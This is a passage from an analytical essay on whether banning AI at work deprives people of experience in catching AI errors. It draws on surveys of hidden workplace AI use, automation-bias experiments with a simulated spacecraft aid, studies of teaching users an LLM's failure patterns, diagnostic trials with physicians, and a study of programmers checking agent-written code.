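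Many people keep using AI at work despite restrictions. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites a 2025 global study of 48,000 people in which 58% of employees regularly used AI for work, 44% admitted using it in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it. The 44% is not the share who defied bans, because pasting a client's data into an approved tool may also break policy.

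People also get around restrictions on whole countries. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China or Russia. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) searched scientific papers posted before peer review for words that early ChatGPT used unusually often, such as "delve". They estimated that authors had used ChatGPT in about 12.6% of these papers by August 2023, and that use was higher in restricted countries than elsewhere. Scientists who don't write in English every day have more reason to use ChatGPT, but use was still higher in restricted countries when the comparison covered only Asian countries where English is not an official language. However, someone who uses AI only to polish an abstract will rarely see it invent a source.

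There is little evidence from inside workplaces that ban AI. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, some of whom rely on AI to work around inaccessible software. Eight of them worked for companies that banned generative AI, and the interviewers heard about secret use in this group. Another participant, whose company allowed some AI, told the company about their own use only in "quite generic" terms because they feared that details would lead to new restrictions. One senior participant had "turned a blind eye" to colleagues' use several times.

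People who hide their AI use still meet failures. A court clerk who secretly asks a chatbot for a summary and finds an invented witness learns something that a clerk who obeys the ban does not. But the clerk can't discuss it with colleagues, ask a more experienced one whether this happens often, or report it to whoever chooses the court's software. Nick van der Meulen, a researcher at MIT, told Canadian HR Reporter that a ban drives use underground, "and then you have no idea of what the risks are". His research centre interviewed more than 70 executives at 50 organisations for MIT Sloan Management Review's *Bring Your Own AI*, which concludes that bans won't work. Executives are poorly placed to count what staff hide from them, so this is better evidence of what managers worry about than of how often staff use AI in secret.

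The interviews by Xia and colleagues show that people learn less about AI tools when they stop discussing them with colleagues. A copywriter said that a team works out what a tool is bad at much faster when several people try it and compare notes. An accountant checks AI answers with colleagues. A software architect who prefers to experiment alone admitted that this leaves gaps, because he learns only the parts that interest him. A social media manager who used AI to fix a colleague's spreadsheet let her think he had done it himself, so she learned nothing about the tool, including whether to double-check the formula.

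Secrecy also changes which skill people practise. Xia and colleagues found that workers who hide their AI use learn to recognise and remove its telltale signs. A lecturer, for example, strips out words like "delves" and "underscores". Frequent users relied on much the same skill to pick out AI-written articles, and it has little to do with judging whether a statement is true. Hiding AI use may even make oversight worse, because a reviewer who doesn't know that AI wrote a passage has no reason to look for the errors AI tends to make.

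Bans do not cause all of this concealment. Xia and colleagues excluded anyone whose employer prohibited AI and still found plenty of it. Some interviewees feared that colleagues would look down on them, and others thought nobody cared how they did their work. One cybersecurity engineer kept quiet because her employer's policy was still in draft, although she believed that "everyone uses AI in one way or another". A vague rule can therefore keep people quiet about as effectively as a strict one, and lifting a ban will not by itself lead them to disclose their AI use.

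### How many uses it takes to meet a failure

Even someone who uses AI freely may never meet a particular failure mode. Suppose that it appears in a share p of uses, and that each use is independent of the others. The chance of missing it every time in n uses is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of meeting it at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

The table gives the result for a failure mode that appears once in 100 uses and for one that appears once in 1,000. A failure that the user doesn't notice teaches nothing, so the table also shows what happens if the user notices only one in five. (That share is an assumption, chosen to show the effect.)

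| Share of uses with the failure | Share of those that the user notices | Chance of noticing it at least once in 20 uses | In 300 uses | In 3,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | All | 18% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 1% | One in five | 4% | 45% | Over 99% |
| 0.1% | All | 2% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.1% | One in five | 0.4% | 6% | 45% |

Occasional use teaches people very little about rare failures. Someone who uses AI once every working day reaches 300 uses in a little over a year, but someone who uses it once a week needs almost six years. The Danish figures for daily use (8% without encouragement and 21% with it) therefore matter more here than the figures for having ever tried a chatbot.

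Professionals who hide their AI use also miss the chance to learn about failures from their colleagues. Suppose 20 clerks in an office each use AI 300 times, and a failure mode appears once in 1,000 uses. Each clerk has a 26% chance of meeting it, but over their combined 6,000 uses, the chance that at least one of them does is over 99%. If that clerk tells the others, the whole office knows that the problem exists, but if all 20 are hiding their use, most of them will never hear about it. Knowing about a failure second-hand may be worth less than having been caught out by it.

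People who start using AI after a failure mode has become rarer need more uses to encounter it. If its frequency has fallen from 1% of uses to 0.1%, a person who started early had a 95% chance of encountering it within 300 uses. A person who starts now needs about 3,000 uses for the same chance, or roughly 13 years at one use per working day. A two-year ban could therefore affect which failures people have seen for much longer than two years.

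Late starters don't necessarily let more errors through, because there are also fewer errors to catch. If 1% of 1,000 summaries are faulty, a practised clerk who catches 70% of the 10 faulty ones misses three. If only 0.1% are faulty, a clerk who catches none misses one. Lost practice matters more if a single miss is very harmful, or if the office now produces so many AI summaries that the number of faulty ones hasn't fallen. It also matters if seeing many failures early teaches people something general about where to look.

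The formula's main weakness is that it treats all uses alike. A lawyer who asks for obscure precedents will meet invented cases far sooner than one who tidies up emails. In one test that Kreitmeir and Raschky cite, 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong. At that rate, someone who asked five questions would have a 97% chance of getting at least one wrong answer, but a lower chance of meeting any particular kind of mistake. So a rule that permits AI only for trivial tasks can leave n high while pushing p close to zero for the failures that matter at work.

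### When a rule works like a hot stove

People also stop using things without being told to. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called one consequence the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell explains how avoiding options that seem bad biases people's beliefs about them. People who overrate an option keep using it, and the results lower their opinion, but people who underrate it stop using it and so never see results that could raise theirs. Denrell shows that the bias also arises when people use the option less rather than avoid it completely.

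Imagine that 100 clerks try an AI tool that gets nine summaries in ten right. About ten of them get a bad summary on their first try and give up, convinced that the tool is useless. The other 90 keep using it and, if they check their results, learn that it fails about one time in ten. On average, the clerks now think the tool is worse than it is, although none of them ignored any evidence they had.

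A ban can do the same to a whole institution. An employer that forbids AI after one embarrassing failure sees no further results that might change its mind, and neither do its staff. This is most likely when the ban covers everyone and has no review date. It is less likely if somebody still tests the tools and reports back, or if the employer watches what happens elsewhere, like the judge who hoped to learn from other courts' mistakes.

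Restrictions can leave individuals trusting AI too little or too much. Under the hot stove effect, only people who were disappointed stop using a tool, so the errors that last are all errors of too much distrust. A ban also stops people who were impressed. Someone who tried ChatGPT twice in December 2022, got two good answers and then came under a ban may still think highly of it. Those answers were weak evidence, because a tool that fails one time in ten gives two good answers in a row 81% of the time.

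The Norwegian students' answers hint that people can be inexperienced with AI and still trust it. Carvajal and colleagues showed them a real ChatGPT answer about the poverty rate in Denmark and asked whether they trusted it. The women used AI less and had noticed fewer failures, but 63% of them trusted the answer at least somewhat, the same share as among the men. One question isn't enough to tell which group was better at judging when to trust ChatGPT, but the women were evidently no warier of it for having used it less.

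Continued use of an AI tool corrects excess trust only when people find out that the tool was wrong. They may not notice silent failures, so a heavy user can remain as overconfident as someone who was barred from using the tool, and in that case the ban has done little harm. A ban does more harm when failures are visible, because a few months of ordinary use would have corrected the overconfidence.

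Ending a ban doesn't immediately undo its effects. In late 2023, Humlum and Vestergaard told randomly selected Danish workers how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save them on their job tasks. Those workers used ChatGPT no more afterwards than workers who weren't told.

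## Being warned of failures compared with experiencing them

Information alone did not change what the Danish workers did. The argument against early restriction depends on a similar claim about failures, that people who have only heard how AI goes wrong are worse at noticing when it does than people who have experienced it.

The cleanest evidence comes from experiments that psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology began in the mid-2000s. Engineering students managed the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft with help from an automated aid. The researchers warned every student that the aid could fail, and some students also saw it fail before the test began.

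The researchers counted two kinds of mistake. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it. A commission error is following automated advice that is wrong. For example, a lawyer using an AI tool to review a contract makes an omission error by overlooking a harmful clause because the tool did not flag it, and a commission error by deleting a harmless clause because the tool flagged it as harmful.

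### Two missed alarms

The life-support system normally kept oxygen, pressure and temperature within range automatically. When a valve leaked or a sensor broke, the aid raised an alarm, named the fault and suggested a repair. Students could check the aid against tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Each reading took a mouse click and disappeared after ten seconds, so the computer had a record of what each student had looked at. Students also had to divide their attention between this work and two small side tasks.

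In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey first gave 24 students a four-hour session on finding and repairing faults by hand. On a second day, they introduced a diagnostic aid, explained that it could fail and told all the students to cross-check it. The students then spent an hour practising with the aid on ten faults. It caught all ten for half the students but missed two for the other half, who learned of the misses from the experimenter's feedback.

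In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only had the warning, 80% failed to notice before the system was in serious trouble. Among those who had seen the aid miss alarms in practice, 18.2% failed to notice. (The groups were tiny: these percentages work out at 8 people in 10 and 2 in 11.)

The warned students knew that the aid could miss a fault, and they had learned to find faults without it. But they took fewer readings while the aid was silent, about 14 a minute compared with 19 in the other group.

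Three faults later, the aid missed another one, and this time the groups did about equally well, with 22.2% and 18.2% failing to notice. The warned students had apparently learned as much from one real miss as the others had from two staged ones.

This is fairly good news for people who start using AI late, since they may catch up as soon as they experience a failure. But most of them may miss that first failure, and they catch up only if they find out about it. In the simulation, a missed fault eventually pushed the oxygen or pressure far out of range, whereas a silent failure, such as an invented witness, produces no such warning sign.

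### Experience of one failure did not help with another

On the last fault in the test, the aid raised the alarm but named the wrong cause, and 74% of the students followed its advice. Those who had seen it miss alarms during practice did no better than the rest. They had learned to watch the system when the aid raised no alarm, but when it gave a diagnosis, both groups checked only about 60% of the relevant readings.

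Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier Berlin experiment that found the reverse. Students who had experienced wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been warned, but they didn't look at the system more often when the aid was silent. In both experiments, people learned about the kind of failure they had experienced but seemed to learn nothing about the other kind, even though the same machine produced both.

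This is partly to the students' credit, because they judged each function of the aid on its own record rather than distrusting everything after one bad experience. An older study cited in the paper, however, found that distrust of one function spread to others. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function people will rely on.

That was feasible for an aid with two main functions, but a chatbot can invent a case, misstate a real one, leave out the paragraph that matters or apply the law of the wrong state. A lawyer who has been caught out by an invented case will probably check afterwards that cases exist, but may not check that the chatbot has described them accurately.

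The Berlin results also weaken the case against bans. If experience teaches people only about the failures they have met, two years of ordinary use will leave them unprepared for failures that were rare or went unnoticed. The results also make it harder to argue that what people learn from one model will help them with the next. If students didn't apply a lesson about one function of a machine to another, a clerk who learned about invented citations in 2023 may not be any better at spotting a later model's errors.

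### One wrong diagnosis

The largest of the Berlin experiments on this question, reported by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey in *Misuse of automation* (2010), concerned commission errors. All 88 student participants had first passed a test of finding faults by hand. The researchers told them the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should always check a diagnosis before confirming it.

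For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. All students then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. Of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before, 9 (20.4%) followed the later wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had (4.5%). The difference is statistically significant, but it amounts to only seven students.

The researchers also asked the students in the longer session how far they trusted the aid. Trust dropped sharply after an early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. But students who had seen the early failure checked more thoroughly throughout the session, looking at 97.4% of the readings they needed for a full check, against 92.0% for the others. So people can keep a habit of checking after the distrust that started it has faded, at least for two hours.

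Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) published these results again, alongside another experiment, in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, so the two papers should not count as separate confirmations. They also warn that people build up experience with real systems over months and years, which laboratory studies have to compress into a few hours. These experiments did not test whether participants would still remember a lesson a year later.

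### Checking without noticing

Some students checked the right readings but could not report them correctly, a problem that neither a warning nor a rule about verification would solve. Mouse-click records show that, of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis at the end of the 2010 experiment, 5 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. When the researchers questioned them straight afterwards, 4 of the 5 could not say correctly what they had just looked at. Three of them reported a normal nitrogen flow when the figure on the screen had been much too low.

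Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". In Manzey and colleagues' other experiment, it was more common than skipping the check. Of the 18 students who followed a wrong diagnosis, 11 had looked at everything necessary. Students who caught the mistake slowed down at the readings that contradicted the aid, while those who missed it spent no longer on these readings than on any others.

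Many court rules and office policies call for the same behaviour that failed here. A clerk can attach a printed copy of every cited case, as Judge Wingate now requires, and still not notice that one of them is about something else. The printouts help a second reader and would expose a case that does not exist. They help less with a misreading, because someone has to read attentively to notice it.

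### What the students learned from failure

As far as the records show, the only change in the students who saw the aid fail was that they kept checking its diagnoses. The researchers had told everyone that the aid could fail, so seeing it happen taught these students no new fact. They also needed no special skill at spotting suspicious output because, as Manzey and colleagues point out, the readings unmistakably contradicted a wrong diagnosis for anyone who had been through the training.

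This only partly supports the premise about instruction, because people in Berlin had gained the knowledge from instruction but did not act on it. The experiments show that a warning is a poor way to get people to check, but not that practised users develop tacit knowledge of which output to check. They also didn't measure sensitivity (d′), so they don't show how well anyone could tell a sound diagnosis from a faulty one at a glance.

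The students also got their experience from a training session, which lasted one hour and included two staged failures. Employers could run similar sessions for staff who have never used AI at work, and some could keep planting errors in real work afterwards. The Berlin results support the premise only if "instruction" means being warned of failures. If it includes practice of this kind, they count against the premise, because a short course worked well.

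### Why a leading review is more pessimistic

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), the best-known review of the field, seems to contradict these experiments, even though Dietrich Manzey worked on all of them and co-wrote the review with Raja Parasuraman. The review concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". It adds that researchers have found this bias in both experts and beginners, and that simple practice does not cure complacency.

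In the Berlin experiments, staged failures made mistakes less common but did not eliminate them. Of the 44 students who had experienced an early failure, 2 still followed the wrong diagnosis, and 2 of 11 still overlooked the missed alarm. A review's claim that training does not prevent automation bias is therefore compatible with a trainer's claim that it cuts errors by three quarters. Manzey seems to have seen no conflict, since the 2012 paper recommends considering experience of failures when training people to use such aids, and cites the review in support.

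The review attributes complacency to divided attention. People check an automated system less when other tasks compete for their time. This explanation is harder to reconcile with the argument about restriction, because knowing how a system fails doesn't give people more time to check it. The judge with several thousand open cases would still struggle to check AI output after any amount of practice with AI, and a lighter caseload might improve oversight in that court more than lifting a ban or running a course would.

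### Teaching people where a language model fails

Unlike the spacecraft aid, which had a few functions and an obvious right answer, language models can be used for almost any task, and nobody can list in advance everything they get wrong. Researchers have therefore tried to find a model's failure modes automatically and teach them to its users. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) describes this method in four stages.

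1. Researchers give the model a large set of questions and separate the ones it gets wrong from the ones it gets right.
2. Software looks for patterns among the wrong answers and describes each in words, such as "linear equations in one variable".
3. The researchers turn each description into advice, such as not to use the model for linear equations, and teach it to people with practice questions.
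4. They test whether the people now use the model more sensibly.

Two numbers help decide which patterns are worth teaching. Let G be the group of questions that fit a pattern, W all the questions the model got wrong, and C all those it got right. Bars around a group mean the number of questions in it, and ∩ means the questions that belong to both groups.

coverage = |G ∩ W| / |W|

error ratio = |G ∩ W| / |G ∩ C|

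Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fit the pattern. The error ratio compares wrong answers with right ones inside the group.

Suppose a court tests an AI tool on 1,000 questions and it gets 100 wrong. Sixty of the questions concern filing deadlines, and the tool gets 30 of those wrong. The pattern "questions about deadlines" then has a coverage of 30%, because it includes 30 of the 100 errors, and an error ratio of 1, because the tool gets as many of these questions wrong as right. Another 500 questions involve long documents, of which the tool gets 60 wrong and 440 right. "Questions about long documents" has twice the coverage, but an error ratio of only 0.14. The deadline pattern is the better one to teach, because a clerk who took a warning about long documents seriously would distrust 440 correct answers.

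Stringham and colleagues treated an error ratio of 0.5 as high enough to teach, meaning the model is wrong at least one time in three. They add that a hospital might reasonably choose a lower threshold. On a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems, sorted by the skill each one tests, GPT-3.5 exceeded the threshold on five skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o exceeded it on only one, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors.

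A course on GPT-4o's mathematics would therefore be short, but by this measure it would omit almost nine tenths of the errors. If errors become more scattered as models improve, there is less for a course to teach and probably less for users to learn from experience. But two models are weak evidence for such a trend. Three Claude models of the same period had between four and seven such skills each, and sorting the problems differently might reveal other patterns.

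### A null result on exam questions

Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, were the first to carry out all four stages. They tried the method on two tasks. In one, people judged whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light, with help from image-recognition software. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, which gave an answer and a one-sentence explanation.

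Their lessons were closer to staged experience than to a warning. In each lesson, a person attempted an example with the AI's answer on screen, then learned whether they and the AI had each been right. They saw the general rule and more examples of the same kind only after this feedback. At the end they repeated any lesson they had got wrong. Everyone in the study, including people who took no lessons, first read a short card about the AI's purpose and accuracy.

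The table shows the percentage of correct answers under each condition.

| Condition | Blurred road images | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| Person with AI, after the lessons | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| Person with AI, after practice and feedback without the rules | 80.4 | Not tested |
| Person with AI, no lessons, but with advice shown during the test | 81.4 | 69.8 |
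| Person with AI, after the lessons and with advice shown | 79.9 | 73.7 |

The lessons helped people with the images but not with the exam questions. On the images, practice with feedback but no stated rules gave a smaller improvement that was not statistically significant. The two scores, 82.6% with rules and 80.4% without, are too close to separate with about 50 people in each group, and the version without rules also drew its examples from patterns found by a different method. The results therefore don't establish that people need the rule as well as the experience.

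Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons for the null result. GPT-3.5 could answer far more of the questions correctly than the participants could, so people who doubted its answer often had no better one. Its explanations also sometimes included statements of uncertainty, which warned participants whether or not they had received lessons.

A third possible reason is that people in the 2023 study learned their lessons properly, but the lessons were too vague to use. Stringham and colleagues ran that study's pattern-finding method on models whose weak areas they already knew, and had another AI model score how well each description matched those areas, from 1 to 5. The method never averaged more than 3.25, and they judged that descriptions scoring 3 often leave out something important. Simply showing GPT-4o the wrong answers and asking what they had in common worked better in most cases.

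### Predicting a failure without knowing the answer

Stringham and colleagues also objected to how the earlier study measured success. A person may realise that the model is probably wrong and still get the question wrong because they don't know the answer either. That realisation is useful for oversight, because a clerk who suspects a summary can open the transcript or ask someone, even if they could not have written a better summary from memory.

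They therefore ran a new test with the lessons from 2023. Before and after the lessons, 20 people judged the same 20 exam questions, saying for each whether they would use the AI, would not use it or were unsure. Eighteen of the 20 people did better the second time. The average improvement was nearly one standard deviation (d = 0.88), and researchers usually call a d above 0.8 large. This d compares two averages and is not the d′ that measures sensitivity.

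The result is weaker than it looks because some of the gain could come from judging the questions a second time. The study had no control group that did this without lessons in between. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, whom Stringham and colleagues recruited after a pilot with paid online workers went badly.

The scoring is another reason for doubt, because most of the improvement could have come from questions about which the lessons taught nothing. Five of the 20 questions fitted none of the lessons, and the right response was to recognise that. The score on these questions was 0% before the lessons, as expected from people who hadn't yet seen them, and 63% afterwards. If these five counted towards the overall scores like the rest, they alone would have raised the average by about 16 points. The whole average gain was 11 points for people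 with graduate training in computer science and 20 for everyone else.

The results by subject are more informative. Before the lessons, people judged correctly whether the AI could handle elementary mathematics 60% of the time, and afterwards 92%. For general facts about the world, the figure rose from 13% to 87%. The lessons mentioned both subjects directly. But on four subjects that the lessons did not mention, people got worse:

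| Subject | Correct before the lessons | Correct after the lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| Statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Stringham and colleagues think that people applied the lessons too broadly. One lesson was that the model does well on questions related to sociology. People seem to have extended this to moral dilemmas, where the model did badly, and so trusted it too much. They expected it to fail on 16 of these questions before the lessons and on only 3 afterwards. Another lesson was that the model does badly on calculations. People apparently took this to cover machine learning, where the model mostly did well, and so trusted it too little.

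This supports the premise about instruction better than anything from Berlin. The participants remembered the rules and tried to use them, but a one-line rule doesn't specify when it stops applying. Someone who had tried many moral dilemmas on GPT-3.5 and learned which answers were wrong might have known that such dilemmas are very different from sociology questions. This is only a guess, because the study had no experienced users for comparison. A longer rule with a few counterexamples might have worked as well as experience.

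### Physicians with twenty hours of training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 clinical trial in Pakistan that was closer to professional work than exam questions are. The participants were licensed physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their output critically. The trial examined what happened when the AI's advice was wrong.

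The researchers gave 44 of these physicians six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. A random half could consult GPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, while the rest could consult recommendations with errors the researchers had planted in three of the six cases. Participants didn't have to use the advice and could also consult ordinary reference sources. Three physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the reasoning.

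Physicians given sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. The flawed advice contained errors in only three of the six cases, so the gap in those three was probably about twice as large, or 28 points, assuming the other three were unaffected.

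These physicians still made commission errors after 20 hours of instruction. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because both groups had taken it. Untrained physicians might have lost 25 points instead of 14, which would mean the training helped a lot, or they might have lost the same 14, which would mean it didn't help at all. Measuring the effect of the training would have required an untrained group that saw the same flawed advice.

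The trial also did not compare instruction with experience. That would require two groups with the same 20 hours of training, one of which spent part of the time diagnosing cases with faulty AI advice and then learning where it had misled them. The Berlin experiments suggest that this group would do better, at least on similar errors, but nobody seems to have run such a trial with physicians and a language model.

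A second trial in Pakistan, in 2026, also tested warnings, but showed them with each case as the physicians worked. Its 72 participants gained 7.6 points. The physicians didn't have to remember these warnings, which may be why they helped somewhat when the general warnings in Berlin did so little. An employer could add such warnings for all staff, including people who have never used AI before. The warnings would make up for some of the missing experience, but people may stop noticing them if they appear on every case for years.

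### Whether to teach before or after the first failure

If warnings are weak and experience is patchy, a sensible course would combine them, and the order may matter. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (Gogovi, 2026) describes a 13-week course at Lehigh University on using AI to review academic literature. Each weekly class had about 45 minutes of teaching, 75 minutes of practice with AI tools and 20 minutes of discussion.

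Some of what the course taught is easy to write down as a rule. Students learned to check every reference that a general chatbot produces from memory, but only a sample of about a quarter of the details that a specialised tool extracts from a paper it is given. A clerk banned from using AI could learn that rule quickly. Somebody would have to keep it up to date, because the error rates it is based on change with each new model.

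Gogovi also reports that lessons on types of AI error went better when students had already encountered those errors. This fits the Berlin results, and it would count against employers' plans to train staff before letting them use AI. But it is one teacher's impression of one class, and no second class took the lessons in the opposite order.

The course's survey results can't supply the missing evidence. Students felt much more confident about detecting hallucinations at the end of the course than at the start (d = 1.45), but without a control group, we can't tell how much of that increase would have come from another semester of using AI. Confidence can also be a poor guide to skill, as it was among the readers who judged AI-written articles.

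## Whether everyday use teaches people to catch errors

Those students might have become just as good at detecting hallucinations by using AI for another semester without any lessons. The argument against early restriction depends on something like this being true, because a ban mostly takes away ordinary use. In the Berlin experiments, researchers staged the failures and made sure students found out about them, but people at work rarely get that kind of help.

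### When experience makes intuition reliable

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether to trust experienced professionals' hunches. Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career showing how often intuition goes wrong, compared views with Gary Klein, a longtime researcher of firefighters and others whose intuition serves them well, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), and they found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that intuition is a kind of recognition, in which a cue brings a remembered pattern to mind. People can develop it only if the cues reliably go with particular outcomes and they get long practice with quick, clear feedback.

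Nurses in one neonatal unit had both reliable cues and enough practice to learn them. They could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about specific babies, identified the signs they were using, and taught those signs in a course for new nurses. A stock trader may have as much practice and feel just as sure, but has few reliable cues to learn because prices already reflect whatever the public knows. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise judging a hunch by how the person learned, not by how confident they are.

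Robin Hogarth, another psychologist, called a learning environment "kind" if it provides plentiful and accurate feedback, and "wicked" if the feedback is missing, poor or misleading. His best-known example is a New York doctor of the early 1900s who was famous for diagnosing typhoid early. The doctor felt each patient's tongue without washing his hands between patients, so he infected the people he had diagnosed, and each new case seemed to confirm his skill.

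Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, compare the cases people learn from with the cases they later have to judge. They call the environment kind if the two differ only by chance, but when the differences are systematic, more experience may not help. For example, a manager who hires only applicants with high test scores never finds out how the low scorers would have done, no matter how many people the manager hires.

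A clerk who uses AI every day learns from the errors that someone discovers, which is little help in catching the kinds that usually go unnoticed. Thousands of uses might teach the clerk a lot about invented citations, because opposing counsel will point them out, but nothing about invented witnesses. This experience also becomes less useful when a new model replaces the old one, though people tend to assume that what they learned still applies.

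It is less clear whether AI errors come with reliable cues. The frequent users who recognised AI-written articles relied on vocabulary and style, which are little help in spotting errors because a language model writes false sentences as smoothly as true ones. The type of task is a better guide. For example, GPT-3.5 often failed on a few particular mathematical skills. So users can learn where errors are likely, and the bigger obstacle is probably getting feedback.

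### How correct output rewards not checking

Checking takes time, and most checks find nothing. Suppose that a check takes c minutes, that a share p of outputs is faulty, and that each faulty output costs the organisation L minutes if it gets through. Checking is worth the organisation's time if:

c < p × L

The user, however, experiences only the failures whose costs come back to them. If these are a share v of the total, checking seems worthwhile to the user only if:

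c < p × v × L

Suppose a clerk takes 10 minutes to check a summary, one summary in 100 is faulty, and each faulty summary the clerk doesn't check wastes 50 hours of the court's time. Skipping a check then wastes 30 minutes of the court's time on average. If the clerk has to make up the lost time for only one failure in five, skipping a check seems to take 6 minutes of the clerk's time on average and saves 10. The clerk therefore learns from experience to stop checking, although the court loses three times as much time as the clerk saves.

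Once people check less, they see fewer failures. If a tool gets one summary in ten wrong, a clerk who carefully checks 100 summaries will find about 10 errors. A clerk who checks only 20 of them, and hears about a tenth of the errors in the rest, will learn of about three. The tool looks more than three times as reliable to the second clerk, who then has a reason to check even less. This is roughly the reverse of the hot stove effect, in which people who avoid a tool miss its successes.

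In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI and heard about this drift toward carelessness. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another had become careful again after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

Checking less after a good run can be reasonable rather than complacent. Someone who has carefully checked 200 outputs and found no errors can be fairly sure that the error rate is below about 1.5%. But it is a mistake to count unchecked outputs as correct.

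### Thirty-six programmers and a coding agent

After the interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to testing the premise about contact. They recruited 36 people aged 19 to 35 with at least basic Python programming skills and gave each of them six short tasks, such as adding up members' charges or putting a waiting list in order. An AI agent wrote the code. Participants could read and edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent. Before submitting the code, they had to get it to pass automatic checks, which the researchers said covered only basic functionality.

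In two of the six tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had an obvious fault that made the checks fail, and a comment explained why. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which passed the checks but broke a written requirement. For instance, the billing code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could expose this by entering a charge and an equal refund for the same member, which should have left a balance of zero.

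Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. When they handed in code that still had a silent defect, they rated their confidence that it met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a specific problem, but not the one in the code | 5 |
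| Produced output that showed the defect, but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Few of the misses came from not checking. In the largest group of misses, people reran an example that already worked or asked the agent to check its own code, and neither was likely to reveal a problem. The five people who had the evidence on screen and missed it resemble the Berlin students who opened the right readings and could not report them.

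Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, although repairs must account for some of the difference. They also rated their checking as more thorough when they caught the defect (4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.49), but they gave those ratings after finding it, which may have made them feel more thorough. Mouse and keyboard activity was a poor measure of how well people checked. People who fixed a defect spent a larger share of the task not typing, perhaps because they were reading.

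Participants who often delegated long tasks to AI agents were about as good at fixing silent defects as those who rarely did, which is the most important result for the argument about restriction. Participants with more Python skill did better. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced ones 57.1%.

Both results come from only 36 people, including six beginners and seven advanced programmers. In a group that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.33 to be statistically significant, and the one for Python skill was 0.34. The study could easily have missed a modest benefit of AI experience. It does make a large benefit less likely, at least for defects that programmers had to find by comparing the code with a list of requirements, without needing to know how any particular AI tends to behave.

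### Better results in the second round

The tasks came in two rounds of three. Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). They checked beyond the compulsory tests about 91% of the time in both rounds. They improved most clearly at recognising defects that their own tests had exposed, which they did in 11 of 15 cases in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second.

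Between rounds, the researchers showed participants the results of their first three solutions. For many, this must have been the first sign that code could pass the checks and still be wrong. One participant, who had expected three successes and got two, concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly from then on.

This would fit the theory well, since a programmer who gets results after three tasks is in a much kinder learning environment than one who never gets any. But every participant got both the results and the practice, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A second group that went straight on to the next three tasks without seeing its results would have shown how much the feedback added. Dissanayake and colleagues also didn't report whether suspicious participants started "fixing" code that was already correct, so some of the gain could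 be a shift in the criterion.

Participants remained about as confident after seeing the results. Their average confidence on tasks with a silent defect was 4.17 in the first round and 4.09 in the second.

The order of the tasks may have mattered too. Participants who met a silent defect immediately after an obvious fault fixed 12 of 24 (50%). Those who had one correct task in between fixed 1 of 11 (9.1%). It is tempting to conclude that a single success is enough to undo the lesson of a failure, but the second figure comes from just six people. Taking all the tasks together, participants fixed about the same share of silent defects after an obvious fault (40%) as before one (38.9%). What stands out is how badly those six people did, not how well the others did. (The published figures also disagree by one task. Forty per cent of 35 defects is 14, but 12 and 1 make 13. If the missing one belongs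 to the group of six, their rate was 18.2%.)

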